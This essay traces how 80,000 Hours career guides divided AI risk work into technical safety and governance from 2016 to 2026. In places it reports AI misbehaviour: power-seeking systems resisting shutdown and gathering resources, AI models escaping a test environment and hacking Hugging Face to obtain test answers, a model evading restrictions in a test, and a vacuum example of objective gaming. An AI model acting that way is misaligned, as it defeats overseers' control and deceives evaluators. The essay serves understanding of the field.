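# How career guides divide AI risk work into technical safety and governance

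## What the career guides are and where the split between technical and governance work came from

Career guides for people worried about AI are articles, books and advising services about which jobs would help make advanced AI safe. The best known come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers. Most guides divide the work into technical safety research and governance. Technical safety research uses computer science and mathematics to try to make AI systems safe. Governance covers the policies, laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI, along with the research behind them. The guides also include jobs in security, operations, communications and recruitment. AI alignment, the task of getting an AI system to aim at what its designers or users intend, or at what is good, has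 no fixed place in this scheme. A reader could see it as one branch of the work among several, or as the main task that all the other jobs support.

### 80,000 Hours

Will MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The name refers to the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. In the early years its staff strongly emphasised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. From about 2015 they turned towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy. This change matters to the split between technical and governance work because people choosing a job have to decide what kind of work a problem needs, whereas donors can leave that decision to the charity.

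80,000 Hours is still tied to the effective altruism movement, though a little less closely than before. In a post about the relationship, it described itself as part of the effective altruism community, with the same primary goal. *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (80,000 Hours, 2026) still places the organisation in that "ecosystem" but adds that its audience is now much wider. The target readers are English-speaking students and professionals, typically between 18 and 45, who are altruistic and unusually able. The strategy also counts the language models that serve these people as part of the audience.

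According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, the organisation had received about £45 million by January 2026. More than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker known until recently as Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. No other donor on the list has given more than £2 million. The dates do not quite support the idea that the funder's interest in AI set the guide's priorities, because the first listed grant is from 2017 and 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. The influence of ideas, as opposed to money, began earlier.

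What the organisation offers falls into a few kinds of product. A problem profile is an article arguing that some world problem is or is not worth a career, with ways to work on it. A career review covers one line of work: its value, what it involves, who suits it and how to get in. Beside these there are a job board, one-to-one advising, a headhunting service for employers, a podcast, and since 2025 a video team. 80,000 Hours (2025), in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, gave these figures for its reach:

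| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3.45 million | 4.59 million | 6.61 million |
| Newsletter subscribers at year's end | 179,337 | 279,037 | 562,535 |
| Podcast listening hours | 128,881 | 275,194 | 374,880 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies on the job board | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |
| Costs | $3.15 million | $6.66 million | $10.38 million |

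These figures measure contact rather than influence. Part of the newsletter's growth came from advertising. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, then cut back when an internal analysis suggested that the ads were not bringing in promising users cheaply enough. The job board received nearly a million clicks in 2024, and staff know of 142 people who found a job or other placement through it that year, though they think the true number could be up to three times higher. 80,000 Hours told prospective donors that about a quarter of the clicks went to roles in AI safety and policy. Advising is harder to get than anything on the website, with roughly one call for every seven applications.

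The influence is much easier to see within effective altruism. In the movement's own 2024 survey, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for their getting involved, more than named anything else. The survey only reaches people who joined, so it doesn't measure how the guides affected those who read a page and left. Outside the movement, few people know the organisation. When 80,000 Hours announced a new edition of its career guide with Penguin Random House, for release in May 2026, it cited surveys in which over 95% of college graduates had never heard of it. The self-published 2017 edition had found about 60,000 readers, and the publisher hoped the new one would reach 200,000 within two years. Penguin's *80,000 Hours* page now describes the book as an instant Sunday Times bestseller. It remains a general guide to choosing a career, but 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late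 2025 describes two new chapters on AI, one on the job market and one on why AI is the most pressing issue society faces. Todd's core message in his interview with Qureshi, recorded in May 2026, was that people can help with AI in a surprisingly wide range of ways.

By then 80,000 Hours had already narrowed its own work. In 2025 it announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The staff thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have guessed five years before, and that people had only a short time to influence the outcome before laws and norms became hard to change. The organisation would keep its old articles on other problems online, but it would set a far higher bar for publishing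 new ones and do little or no research on careers unconnected with AI.

One reader replied that 80,000 Hours should have launched the AI project under a separate name and kept a broad career service, since newer and smaller groups could not soon replace the trust and search rankings it had built over thirteen years. The reader argued that people who had spent their careers on nuclear or biological risks were also needed, whether or not they believed in short timelines. 80,000 Hours answered that a separate site remained possible, but that the existing website failed to convey how urgent its staff thought the matter was. It also pointed out that AI had been its top-ranked problem for years, so the change was less abrupt than it looked.

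The 2025 decision set a broad scope, with alignment as only one part of it. The staff's test for new work became "How much does this work help make AI go better?", which they explicitly preferred to asking how AI-related the work is. Research on pandemics can pass that test. The 2026 strategy gives three examples of the dangers it covers, starting with power-seeking, misaligned AI systems, followed by extreme concentration of power and biological risks that AI makes worse.

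### How 80,000 Hours compares problems and jobs

Advice at 80,000 Hours usually starts from the problem and turns to the job afterwards. The method appears in full in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Open Philanthropy created the first version, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford that has since closed. What its users want to know is marginal value, the good that one more person or one more dollar would do. They split this into three factors:

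good done per extra person = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra person)

The first factor is scale, or how much better the world would be without the problem. The second is solvability. In one rewrite of the framework, 80,000 Hours replaced a qualitative score for solvability with the share of a problem that doubling the resources devoted to it would be expected to solve. The last is neglectedness. When few people work on a problem, one newcomer increases the workforce by a large proportion, and the best opportunities are probably still open.

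Scores run on a logarithmic scale on which two extra points mean ten times as much, so users can add them instead of multiplying. In an invented example, solving a problem would cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points (a score of 16), a thousand people work on it full time (6), and doubling their number would solve 1% of it (4), for a total of 26. In raw numbers, a thousand extra people would remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk, so each would remove a ten-thousandth of a point. The writers tell readers to take such totals with "a lot of salt". They consider a gap of three points or fewer between two problems a close call, and are reasonably confident in the order only when the gap is at least four.

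Personal fit comes in when a particular person has to choose. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines it as the ratio between how productive that person would be in a job over the long term and how productive the other likely takers would be on average. The article, from a series that its publisher stopped updating in 2023, treats the ratio as a multiplier:

total impact = (average impact of the option) × (personal fit)

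If the top 30% of people in a field produce twice the average, someone who expects to be in that group in one job but average in another could do more good in the first, even if the second does up to twice as much good on average. The scoring system gives fit up to four points, which represents a factor of 100. Four points is also the gap at which 80,000 Hours begins to trust its ranking of problems.

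These scores don't settle whether alignment is the main task, because a high score for "risks from AI" covers the whole problem and doesn't show how much of it is alignment. The framework comes with a warning that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an unusually promising part of global health. Someone who scored alignment by itself and then compared it with "AI policy" in general might find a large difference that came mostly from how broadly they had defined each problem.

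Marginal value also differs from importance. Guide writers who think alignment will finally decide the outcome may still tell readers that governance needs people more urgently, because few people do it. Even when a guide sends readers in both directions, this is little evidence of which kind of work its writers consider more important. The framework recommends that a large group working together spread itself over several issues, with each member asking where they have an advantage over the others. Fit would also spread people over several kinds of job even if everyone agreed on which one mattered most.

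### Why alignment, technical safety and governance do not line up

Part of the trouble is the terminology, because "alignment" refers to a result, while "technical research" and "governance" refer to kinds of work. A result can depend on more than one kind of work.

Technical safety research includes more than alignment. A researcher who stops thieves from copying a model makes AI safer without changing the model's aims. Building a sealed environment to hold a system with bad aims is a response to misalignment, but it doesn't correct those aims. Governance work can also serve alignment, as when a law requires companies to test their models for dangerous aims before release. Technical governance, the use of technical expertise to design or inform policy (on computing power or model testing, for example), is both technical and governance work.

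Alignment in the narrow sense would also leave some dangers in place or even make them worse. An AI system that did exactly what its user intended would be very useful to a user planning a coup. Whether preventing this counts as alignment work depends on which half of the definition is used. If alignment means obedience to the user, the coup is a separate problem that needs laws, institutions or security. If it means aiming at what is good, an aligned system would refuse to help, and much more of AI risk falls under alignment, including the awkward question of who decides what is good. Two guides can therefore give the same facts about the work but differ on how central alignment is.

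### The split before it became a career choice

The split between technical and governance work predates the career guides. In 2015 the attendees of a conference on the future of AI contributed to a research agenda, which became the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out that agenda. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

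Their short-term priorities come under three headings. Economics covers forecasts of which jobs machines will take and policies to soften the effects. Law and ethics covers autonomous weapons, privacy, liability for self-driving cars, and how to judge a policy, for instance by whether anyone could check compliance or enforce it. Computer science has four parts. *Verification* means proving that a system meets its formal specification. *Validity* means making sure that the specification itself is right. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can dump out its dirt and clean it up again, for ever. *Security* is protection against outsiders who tamper with the system, and *control* is the human ability to step in once it is running.

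When Russell and colleagues turn to the long term, to AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, they drop the headings for economics and law and keep only the four parts of computer science. Alignment comes under validity, where they discuss how hard it would be to "align" the values of powerful systems with ours. Under control, they discuss systems that do not resist being switched off or having their goals changed, and under security, the "containers" that might hold a system if validity and control both fail.

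The earliest of these lists places cars, weapons and jobs under both computer science and law and policy, but places AI that could escape human control under computer science alone. I would not give this difference too much weight, because the paper's topics are examples and its long-term topics add to the short-term ones. Still, a student who read it in 2015 to find out how to help with superintelligence would have found technical problems, including alignment.

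Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) covered the same material from a funder's perspective in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary report from about 2015. The report, which now carries a warning that its publisher's thinking has changed, says that a philanthropist could fund technical research on robustness, predictability and "goal-alignment", research in law, ethics, economics and policy, or education about either. The field was tiny. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mathematical work on the problem, and the Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, and about 300 applicants requested nearly $100 million in total.

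The report describes two main dangers: that people lose control of an advanced AI agent whose goals conflict with theirs, and that governments or other groups use AI for war, surveillance or social control. Open Philanthropy thought the second might matter as much as the first and noted that the most active organisations had paid it less attention. But it was wary of policy work and called advocacy for regulation premature, because nobody yet understood the risks or the options well. It guessed that technical research was particularly unlikely to lead to regulation.

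A year later, Holden Karnofsky matched each of the two classes of danger with one of the two kinds of work. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 post with the same main title, explained why Open Philanthropy, which he led, would make AI a major priority. He judged the cause by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the same three criteria that 80,000 Hours uses under slightly different names. He divided the risks into accidents, in which a system pursues a goal that its programmers specified badly, and misuse. For accidents, he saw "important technical problems" that researchers could already work on. For misuse, he wanted analysis of strategy and policy, but he was more tentative about its value. He "preliminarily" felt there was useful work to do, and he worried that people paid to think about misuse would have reasons to draw attention to it and so provoke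 bad regulation.

In this scheme, policy deals with misuse and is hardly a way of achieving alignment. But the division was not exact even in Karnofsky's own account. He wrote that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might skimp on precautions, which makes accidents partly a matter of incentives and rules. He also thought technical progress could help with misuse indirectly, because people could turn their attention to it if accidents proved easy to prevent. His plans for "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and similar programmes to bring more people into the field, stressed technical knowledge above all.

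The third version of the split appeared in 2017 in *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute article based on an interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. It divides AI safety research into technical and strategic work. Technical work makes systems more predictable, more transparent and "more robustly aligned with our goals and values". Strategic work covers how society can prepare for powerful AI, including the politics of AI development and ways to discourage arms races. Because 80,000 Hours had already ranked AI at the top by then, the article is better evidence that the split was becoming established in the surrounding community than of where the guides got it.

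Strategy had changed in two ways since 2015. It was now part of AI safety itself and considered relevant to the most extreme risks, and was no longer mainly a response to misuse. Cotton-Barratt also counted surveying the whole field and deciding which work was in short supply as strategy. On that view the strategist partly decides what the technical researcher should do, so the two kinds of work do not look much like parallel branches. His colleague Seb Farquhar had found that strategy, outreach and policy were not keeping up with the growth of the field, and suggested more graduate courses to train people for them. Another colleague, Max Dalton, was modelling how money and people turn into progress, and technical projects fitted the model better because their results are easier to track. This could bias calculations that compare the two kinds of work, because the numbers for technical work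 will be firmer.

The split came from a small circle of people who read and funded one another's work, so these sources are not independent evidence that the division is natural. Dewey helped to write the research agenda and then worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, which had co-funded the Future of Life Institute's grants. Cotton-Barratt worked at Dewey's former institute, whose staff helped 80,000 Hours with its framework. The split was a sensible way for a funder or research manager to arrange proposals. Career advisers then used it for a different purpose, to present a choice that one person makes about a career.

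### How a guide could teach that alignment is the main task

A career guide can state outright that alignment is the main task or that it is one part of a larger effort, but more often it would convey this indirectly, largely through how it defines the problem. If the danger is that AI systems will pursue aims nobody gave them, then alignment is the solution almost by definition, and governance gives researchers more time to achieve it or makes sure that companies adopt it. If the danger is everything that could go badly wrong with advanced AI, including a coup or an engineered plague, then alignment addresses only part of it. Readers can also infer a ranking from order and length, when one path comes first and gets ten paragraphs and the next gets two. They would reasonably infer one, too, if a guide told them to find out whether they are good enough at mathematics for technical research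 and to consider policy if they are not, even if this was meant only as advice about fit.

These signals can conflict. An article may open with a broad definition but follow it with a list of jobs in which technical research is clearly the most prominent, and a reader in a hurry may remember only the list.

The dated versions of the guides are the best evidence of what a newcomer could read in a given year, but they don't show what the newcomer took from it. Logic can help us decide whether sorting jobs into technical and governance work commits anyone to thinking that the problem also has two parts. If it doesn't, the two categories alone are little evidence of what the guides taught, and we have to look at how their writers explained them.

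Counts of people, vacancies and grants are closer to measures of behaviour, but they depend on many things besides belief. Someone may take a policy job because they are bad at mathematics, even if they think alignment matters most, or join an alignment team because it was hiring, even if they think alignment is a minor concern. A large technical workforce would be equally consistent with guides teaching that alignment matters most and with funders finding technical grants easier to judge.

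Surveys let researchers ask people directly what they believe, but most respondents are people who stayed in the field, and they have since learned from other sources. First-person accounts are the only evidence likely to connect a particular page to a particular belief. For example, someone might write that they read a profile, concluded that only technical work counted, and spent two years on a degree they disliked. A handful of such accounts would establish that this happened, but not how often. People who write publicly about their careers also tend to be those for whom something went unusually well or badly.

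## What the 80,000 Hours problem profiles said from 2016 to 2026

A problem profile explains the danger before it describes the jobs, so the profile on AI is where a newcomer would most naturally learn what the jobs are for. 80,000 Hours has rewritten it several times since 2016. Early versions presented alignment as the solution. Later versions still described misaligned AI as the main threat, but no longer presented one kind of work as the answer. 80,000 Hours also gave other dangers from AI their own profiles, so alignment became a smaller part of its coverage of AI risk.

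### 2016 and 2017: alignment as the solution

80,000 Hours released a profile of AI risk in April 2016, shortly after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. The announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, is only a few paragraphs long. It mentions two ways superintelligent machines could cause catastrophe, accidents and misuse. The only remedy it names, which it calls "the main opportunity", is research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics to keep an AI system's actions and goals in line with human intentions, even if the system became much more intelligent than people. It does not mention governments, laws or company rules, or say what to do about misuse.

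Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote the 2017 version, which the website American Security Today reprinted in full. He opens with a line from Clive Cookson, science editor of the Financial Times, who called the problem "a research challenge worthy of the next generation's best mathematical talent". Wiblin warns that a very capable machine will do exactly what people tell it, which may be quite different from what they meant.

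In Wiblin's main example, a drug company gives its algorithms the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. They design a compound that prevents cancer, and people everywhere start taking it. Years later it releases a toxin that kills them all, which serves the goal because people who die young don't get cancer. Wiblin writes that the solution is to ensure that the instructions "really capture what we want it to do". He calls this the control problem or the value alignment problem, and adds: "It's hard to imagine a more important research question." Longer drug trials might also have caught the toxin, which would make the story partly about regulators, but he doesn't draw that lesson.

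Wiblin therefore defined technical research as work in mathematics and AI to solve the control problem, so at this point the term meant much the same as alignment research. He defined strategy research as work on wider questions of how to develop AI safely, such as how governments should regulate it. Using the framework described earlier, he gave the problem 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. The solvability score rested on a guess that doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1%. He did not make separate guesses for technical and strategy research.

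He then lists five ways to help. The first is technical research, because "ultimately the problem will require a technical solution": people will have to find a way to make machines understand and do what we really want. He writes that few people can do this research and that the field is shorter of researchers than of money. He suggests that someone who could complete a PhD at one of the top 20 computer science programmes might be a good fit.

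The order of the routes favours technical research, but their length does not:

| Route in the 2017 profile | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Technical research | 150 words |
| Strategy and policy research | 1,200 words |
| Complementary roles | 350 words |
| Advocacy and capacity building | 350 words |
| Earning to give | 200 words |

The technical passage is short because it ends with a link to a separate career review, whereas the strategy passage includes long lists of think tanks, government offices and useful degrees. Wiblin clearly didn't think AI risk was mainly a job for policy experts, despite the difference in length.

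The strategy passage is the strongest evidence that the profile calls for more than alignment research. Wiblin lists questions about mass unemployment, arms races between countries, AI in warfare and when AI will reach human level. He warns that handling these issues badly could lead to disaster even if researchers solve the technical challenges of controlling a machine intelligence. He also asks how people should choose the goals of a system that will transform society. That question belongs to alignment in the broader sense, but Wiblin puts it under strategy.

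Wiblin's two points are consistent, since a technical solution can be necessary without being enough, but he gives them very different prominence. The need for a technical solution opens the list of routes and repeats a point from the main argument. The warning comes well into the second route, and straight after it he calls strategy "an especially difficult area" in which people can easily do more harm than good. For instance, someone might make an arms race more likely by publicising the advantage that AI would give one country over its rivals.

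The remaining routes mostly support research. Complementary roles are jobs that keep research organisations going, and Wiblin thought people underrated them because the work is less visible. He presented joining and growing the effective altruism movement as a way to increase efforts on "the AI control problem". Earning to give was for people who didn't feel the other roles suited them. He gave three people as examples, none of whom had a job in policy: Paul Christiano, a mathematician who went into technical safety research, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Niel Bowerman, who both managed research at the Future of Humanity Institute.

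Wiblin also answers readers who worry that their skills don't suit the problem. He agrees that they are probably a poor match for research that needs a lot of mathematics, and points them to operational and support roles, but does not mention policy in that passage. A careful reader in 2017 would probably have learned that alignment was the central task, and that the world could still go badly wrong after someone solved it.

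### 2022: misalignment as the main threat

In August 2022, 80,000 Hours published its longest and most detailed profile up to then, Benjamin Hilton's (2022) *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. Hilton wrote it for people who had spent some time on the website but knew little else about effective altruism. The title covers more than alignment. Hilton writes that the risks could arise by accident, for example if nobody finds technical solutions to safety concerns, or deliberately, for example if AI worsens conflict between countries. Holden Karnofsky had divided the risks in much the same way in 2016.

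Hilton first lists technical research on how to create safe AI systems, then strategy research into which risks AI might pose, and then policy research into what companies and governments could do about them. People to put good policies into practice come next, followed by complementary roles such as operations, journalism and earning to give. The profile's summary does not use the word "alignment". Hilton calls several kinds of work "promising options", whereas Wiblin had named one research question and called its answer the solution.

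The detailed argument is much less evenly balanced. In the forum post that introduced the profile, Hilton explained that he had concentrated on what he saw as the biggest issue, "power-seeking" AI. These are systems that can plan, understand their own situation and try to gain power because it would help them reach their goals. He took the argument from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. 80,000 Hours also released a reading of the profile as a podcast episode, and its timings show how much room each subject received:

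| Part of the 2022 profile, read aloud | Time |
|---|---|
| The threat from power-seeking AI | 56 minutes |
| Dangers that would remain without power-seeking | 7 minutes |
| Technical safety research as a way to reduce the risks | 57 seconds |
| Governance as a way to reduce the risks | 59 seconds |
| Practical advice on technical work | 8 minutes |
| Practical advice on governance work | 5 minutes |

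About 23 of the 56 minutes cover what a catastrophe might look like, which Hilton had published as a separate article. Even without those 23 minutes, power-seeking AI gets more than four times as long as all the other dangers combined, including war, new weapons and totalitarian governments. The narrators read out some footnotes, so the times only roughly match the space on the page.

Hilton treats technical research and governance almost equally when he discusses ways to reduce the threat, spending about two minutes on each. His later advice is longer for technical work, mostly because it lists more organisations. This near-equal treatment is consistent with a focus on misaligned AI, because one step in his argument is that people might deploy such systems despite the risk. Laws and company rules can affect that step regardless of how technical research goes.

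The 2022 profile identified misalignment as the main danger but did not identify alignment research as the main job, a difference that would have been easy to miss. Hilton includes among the best arguments against his own view that companies may have to solve alignment anyway to make AI useful. This weakens the case for working on AI risk as a whole only if misalignment is most of the risk, since well-aligned products would do little to stop a war or a dictatorship.

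Hilton was also less sure about policy than about research. He wrote that people did not yet know which policies would be useful. One forum reader who worked on AI policy objected, fearing that newcomers would think such work had no value yet, or that the people doing it did not know what they were doing. Hilton had also written that it would help a great deal if people could "sandbox" an advanced system, meaning keep it in a sealed environment until they were confident it was safe. "That is a policy!" the reader replied, and described an effort to get this kind of testing into the US government's guidance for AI companies.

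Another reader asked why so few people worked on AI risk after so many years. Among other reasons, Hilton mentioned a shortage of experienced people to train newcomers in what he called "(rightly) a very technical field". He was discussing mentoring, so the remark is weak evidence of what the profile taught. It does suggest that he thought of the field as mostly technical, even though he had given governance its own heading and as many seconds as technical work.

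80,000 Hours was still updating the 2022 profile in March 2025. Its staff had also become more confident about policy. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) argued that even technical breakthroughs against misalignment would probably need governance to ensure that developers used them consistently.

### 2025 and late 2026: a narrower problem and more kinds of job

80,000 Hours replaced the 2022 article in July 2025. In an October post, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, Qureshi (2025) explained that the 2022 article had highlighted misaligned power-seeking as the main concern "but didn't focus entirely on it". The new profile covered only the danger that AI systems would take power from humanity, and its main argument no longer included war or totalitarian governments.

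Fenwick and Qureshi (2025), in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, break their case into five claims:

1. People will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals.
2. Such systems may be inclined to seek power and try to disempower humanity.
3. They could succeed, and this would be an existential catastrophe.
4. People might create them without enough safeguards, despite the risks.
5. Few people work on the problem, and more work could help.

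The second claim is that developers cannot reliably control how their systems behave, and that a system with goals they did not intend would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. Fenwick and Qureshi mention in passing that people sometimes call this the alignment problem, a phrase Wiblin had used as part of his name for the solution.

The profile's fourth claim is about companies and governments. AI might develop too quickly for good decisions, or slowly enough for society to become complacent. Developers might think the rewards justify the risk. Companies and countries might drop safeguards to avoid losing to a rival, and many people don't believe the arguments. Technical research could help with some of this, since better tests would make a danger harder to dismiss, but competition between countries is a matter for governance. Although the profile is entirely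 about misaligned AI, alignment research alone could not solve the problem it describes.

Fenwick and Qureshi then describe technical and governance approaches under separate headings, starting with the technical ones. These include several ways of training a system to have safe goals, such as rewarding it according to people's ratings of its answers, and methods for supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors. In one supervision method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge which is more truthful. They also list testing what a system is able and inclined to do, and studying its internal workings.

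Some of the technical work, such as monitoring, sandboxes, traps and off-switches, is meant to ensure that systems could not take power "even if they wanted to", rather than to align them in the narrow sense. In 2017, "technical research" meant solving the control problem by getting the instructions right, which by 2025 was one of several technical approaches.

"The solutions aren't only technical", the governance passage begins, and Fenwick and Qureshi write that governance "has a huge role to play". They list eight approaches:

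- safety policies inside AI companies;
- standards and audits;
- a duty to show that a system is safe before releasing it;
- liability for companies that create dangerous models;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- control of computing power;
- international agreements;
- a pause in building larger models, if this is possible and appropriate.

This is very far from Wiblin's opening sentence about a technical solution, but the technical list is still longer, with 17 examples to eight.

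The order changes again in the career advice. Fenwick and Qureshi tell readers that "you don't need to have a technical background" and list 14 ways to help. Governance and policy comes first, technical safety research second, and work that combines the two third. The rest, in order, are AI hardware, information security, operations, assisting someone who does important work, communications, journalism, forecasting, founding an organisation, building communities, grantmaking and earning to give. Most of the 14, including governance and technical research, get a single sentence each.

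Someone who remembers this list would probably think of AI risk as a field with many kinds of job, with alignment as part of the second kind listed. The order is weaker evidence that the writers considered governance more important. They may have put it first to encourage more readers to try it, or to reassure people who could not do technical research. They also had no special reason to care which of two adjacent items in a list of 14 came first.

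One passage still treats alignment as the central problem. When considering whether more work could reduce the risks, Fenwick and Qureshi cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, most of whom said that alignment was harder to address than other problems in AI. They use this answer about alignment to help judge whether the whole problem is solvable, though they would have needed other evidence to judge the chances of a treaty or a liability law.

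By late 2026, 80,000 Hours had updated this profile and retitled it *Loss of control*. The new version opens with two incidents. In the first, Anthropic's researchers told an AI system called Mythos Preview, as a test, to evade its restrictions and email one of them, and it succeeded. In the second, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to get answers to a cybersecurity test, although nobody had asked them to escape.

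The new title describes an outcome rather than a motive. It suggests a somewhat broader problem, since people could lose control because a system has bad goals, because nobody contained it, or because a company released it too soon. The argument is still about power-seeking, and one step is a little more focused on alignment than before. In 2025 the profile said we don't know how to reliably control the *behaviour* of AI systems, and now it says we can't reliably control what *goals* they develop.

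80,000 Hours changed the evidence much more than the advice. It added a sixth reason people might take too much risk, which is that companies use their newest systems internally with little outside oversight. It also explained more clearly what researchers have not found, such as substantial evidence that AI systems are systematically trying to undermine human control. The examples of work stayed nearly the same, with roughly 770 words on technical work and 260 on governance. All 14 ways to help stayed in the same order.

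### February 2026: loss of control among other AI problems

Between these two versions, 80,000 Hours published *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a general introduction to why it worked on AI. The article starts with the economic effects of AI, which might replace people in the most valuable kinds of work and then speed up science and technology, including research on AI itself. Society could change as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, possibly within decades or less, and would have little time to adapt.

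The overview then lists the challenges that seem most worrying to its writers:

- AI systems with goals of their own might undermine or disempower people.
- Small groups might use AI to gain unprecedented power.
- Bioweapons and other dangerous technologies might become much easier to obtain.
- People might create a large population of digital beings whose welfare matters.
- All of this might lead to conflict and unrest, possibly including a war between great powers.

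Only the first is mainly a problem of misaligned AI. The second includes coups that an obedient system could assist, and aligning AI with users' intentions would not settle how people should treat digital beings. Defining the problem this way makes alignment one part of a larger effort. In 2017 Wiblin mentioned AI in warfare and the choice of goals as questions for strategists. By 2026 several such questions had their own problem profiles.

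The website's menu in spring 2026 had the same structure. 80,000 Hours listed power-seeking AI systems and extreme power concentration among its core problems. Under "emerging priorities" it listed the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment, AI-enhanced decision making and catastrophic misuse of AI. Gradual disempowerment means that people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles, without any system needing to seize power. None of the titles contained the word "alignment".

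AI-enhanced decision making is unusual among the AI problems because it is largely an opportunity. *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, 80,000 Hours' introductory page for people choosing a career, says that AI tools might help people understand the world, make forecasts and coordinate during a period of rapid change. Someone building a forecasting tool could therefore be working on one of these problems without trying to align a more advanced system or regulate it.

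Loss of control stayed at the top. It is the first challenge in the overview, and power-seeking AI is the first item in the menu. But 80,000 Hours also says in the overview that readers can worry about AI without believing that it will transform the economy. AI could help someone design a bioweapon even if it never took over much human work, and 80,000 Hours thinks this might be reason enough to work on AI risks.

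The overview does not rank the kinds of work. It refers readers to the separate profiles and to other career pages, and near the end it advertises vacancies in "AI technical safety and governance". The jobs still come under the two old headings, although the overview now divides the problem into five parts.

### How the two readings fare

| Version | Problem | Solution named | Work listed, in order |
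|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, April 2016 announcement | Accidents or misuse involving superintelligent AI | Research to keep AI aligned with human intentions | That research only |
| Wiblin, 2017 | Machines that follow instructions but not what people meant | Solving the control or value alignment problem | Technical research; strategy and policy; complementary roles; advocacy; earning to give |
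| Hilton, August 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI, above all from power-seeking systems | No single solution | Technical research; strategy research; policy research and implementation; complementary roles |
| Fenwick and Qureshi, July 2025 | Power-seeking AI that disempowers humanity | Technical and governance approaches | Governance; technical research; work combining both; 11 other ways to help |
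| 80,000 Hours, February 2026 overview | Several challenges from rapid change, with loss of control first | No single solution | No ranked list; vacancies in technical safety and governance |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Humanity losing control of advanced AI | Technical and governance approaches | The same 14 ways as in 2025 |

The view that alignment is the main task fits the texts of 2016 and 2017 best. It is hard to read Wiblin's profile as treating alignment as equal to the other routes, because he says what the solution is and then directs readers towards it or towards jobs that support it. His warning about strategy is an exception, but it does not change the general direction of such a long article.

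Whether alignment is still the main task in the later profiles depends on what "alignment" means. If it means the result, an AI system with safe goals, then one could reasonably say that it is, at least in the 2025 profile, because the whole article is about systems whose goals are wrong. The profile also describes governance jobs partly as a way to encourage efforts to build safer systems.

If alignment instead means a kind of research, the same profile gives little support to the claim. Fenwick and Qureshi list that research with monitoring, containment and testing as technical work, and they list governance alongside technical work. People could also keep control by containing dangerous systems or by agreeing not to build them. The February 2026 overview goes further and treats even giving AI systems safe goals as a solution to only some of the problems.

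In 2025, 80,000 Hours moved towards alignment in one respect, by replacing a profile about AI catastrophes in general with one about power-seeking systems, so the table does not show a steady decline in emphasis on alignment. A newcomer who read only the new profile would have found a case more focused on misalignment than Hilton's, but one who started with the website's 2026 overview instead would have seen the same danger listed as the first of several.

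A reader's impression could also depend on how far they read. In the 2017 profile, the summary of ways to help mentions strategic research, but the warning that technical success might not be enough comes much later. The 2025 profile lists technical work first among the approaches but governance first among the jobs. The audio version of Hilton's profile runs over two and a half hours, so many people must have formed their view of it from the summary, which doesn't name alignment research, or from someone else's account.

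*Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* shows some of what one reader took from the 2022 version. Most of the summary covers rapid progress in AI and the dangers of misalignment. It gives one paragraph to the other dangers, and near the end it names technical safety research and governance together in a single sentence. The writer was in a programme for summarising alignment research, so they were hardly a typical newcomer.

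The reader's summary also makes a small mistake by describing everyone in Hilton's estimate as a researcher "working directly on AI alignment". Hilton had estimated how many people worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, and he included some who did strategy, policy and advocacy.

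## How 80,000 Hours describes and ranks the separate career paths

Readers convinced by a problem profile still have to choose a job, so 80,000 Hours refers them to its career reviews, where it sorts them into technical research, governance or something else. The reviews also contain some of its most direct comparisons of the two main kinds of work, and these comparisons changed considerably between 2021 and 2026.

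### Technical research and policy around 2021

Around 2021, 80,000 Hours had separate reviews of technical safety research and of AI policy and strategy. It gave both paths the same recommendation, that the work might be the best way for people well suited to it to have a social impact.

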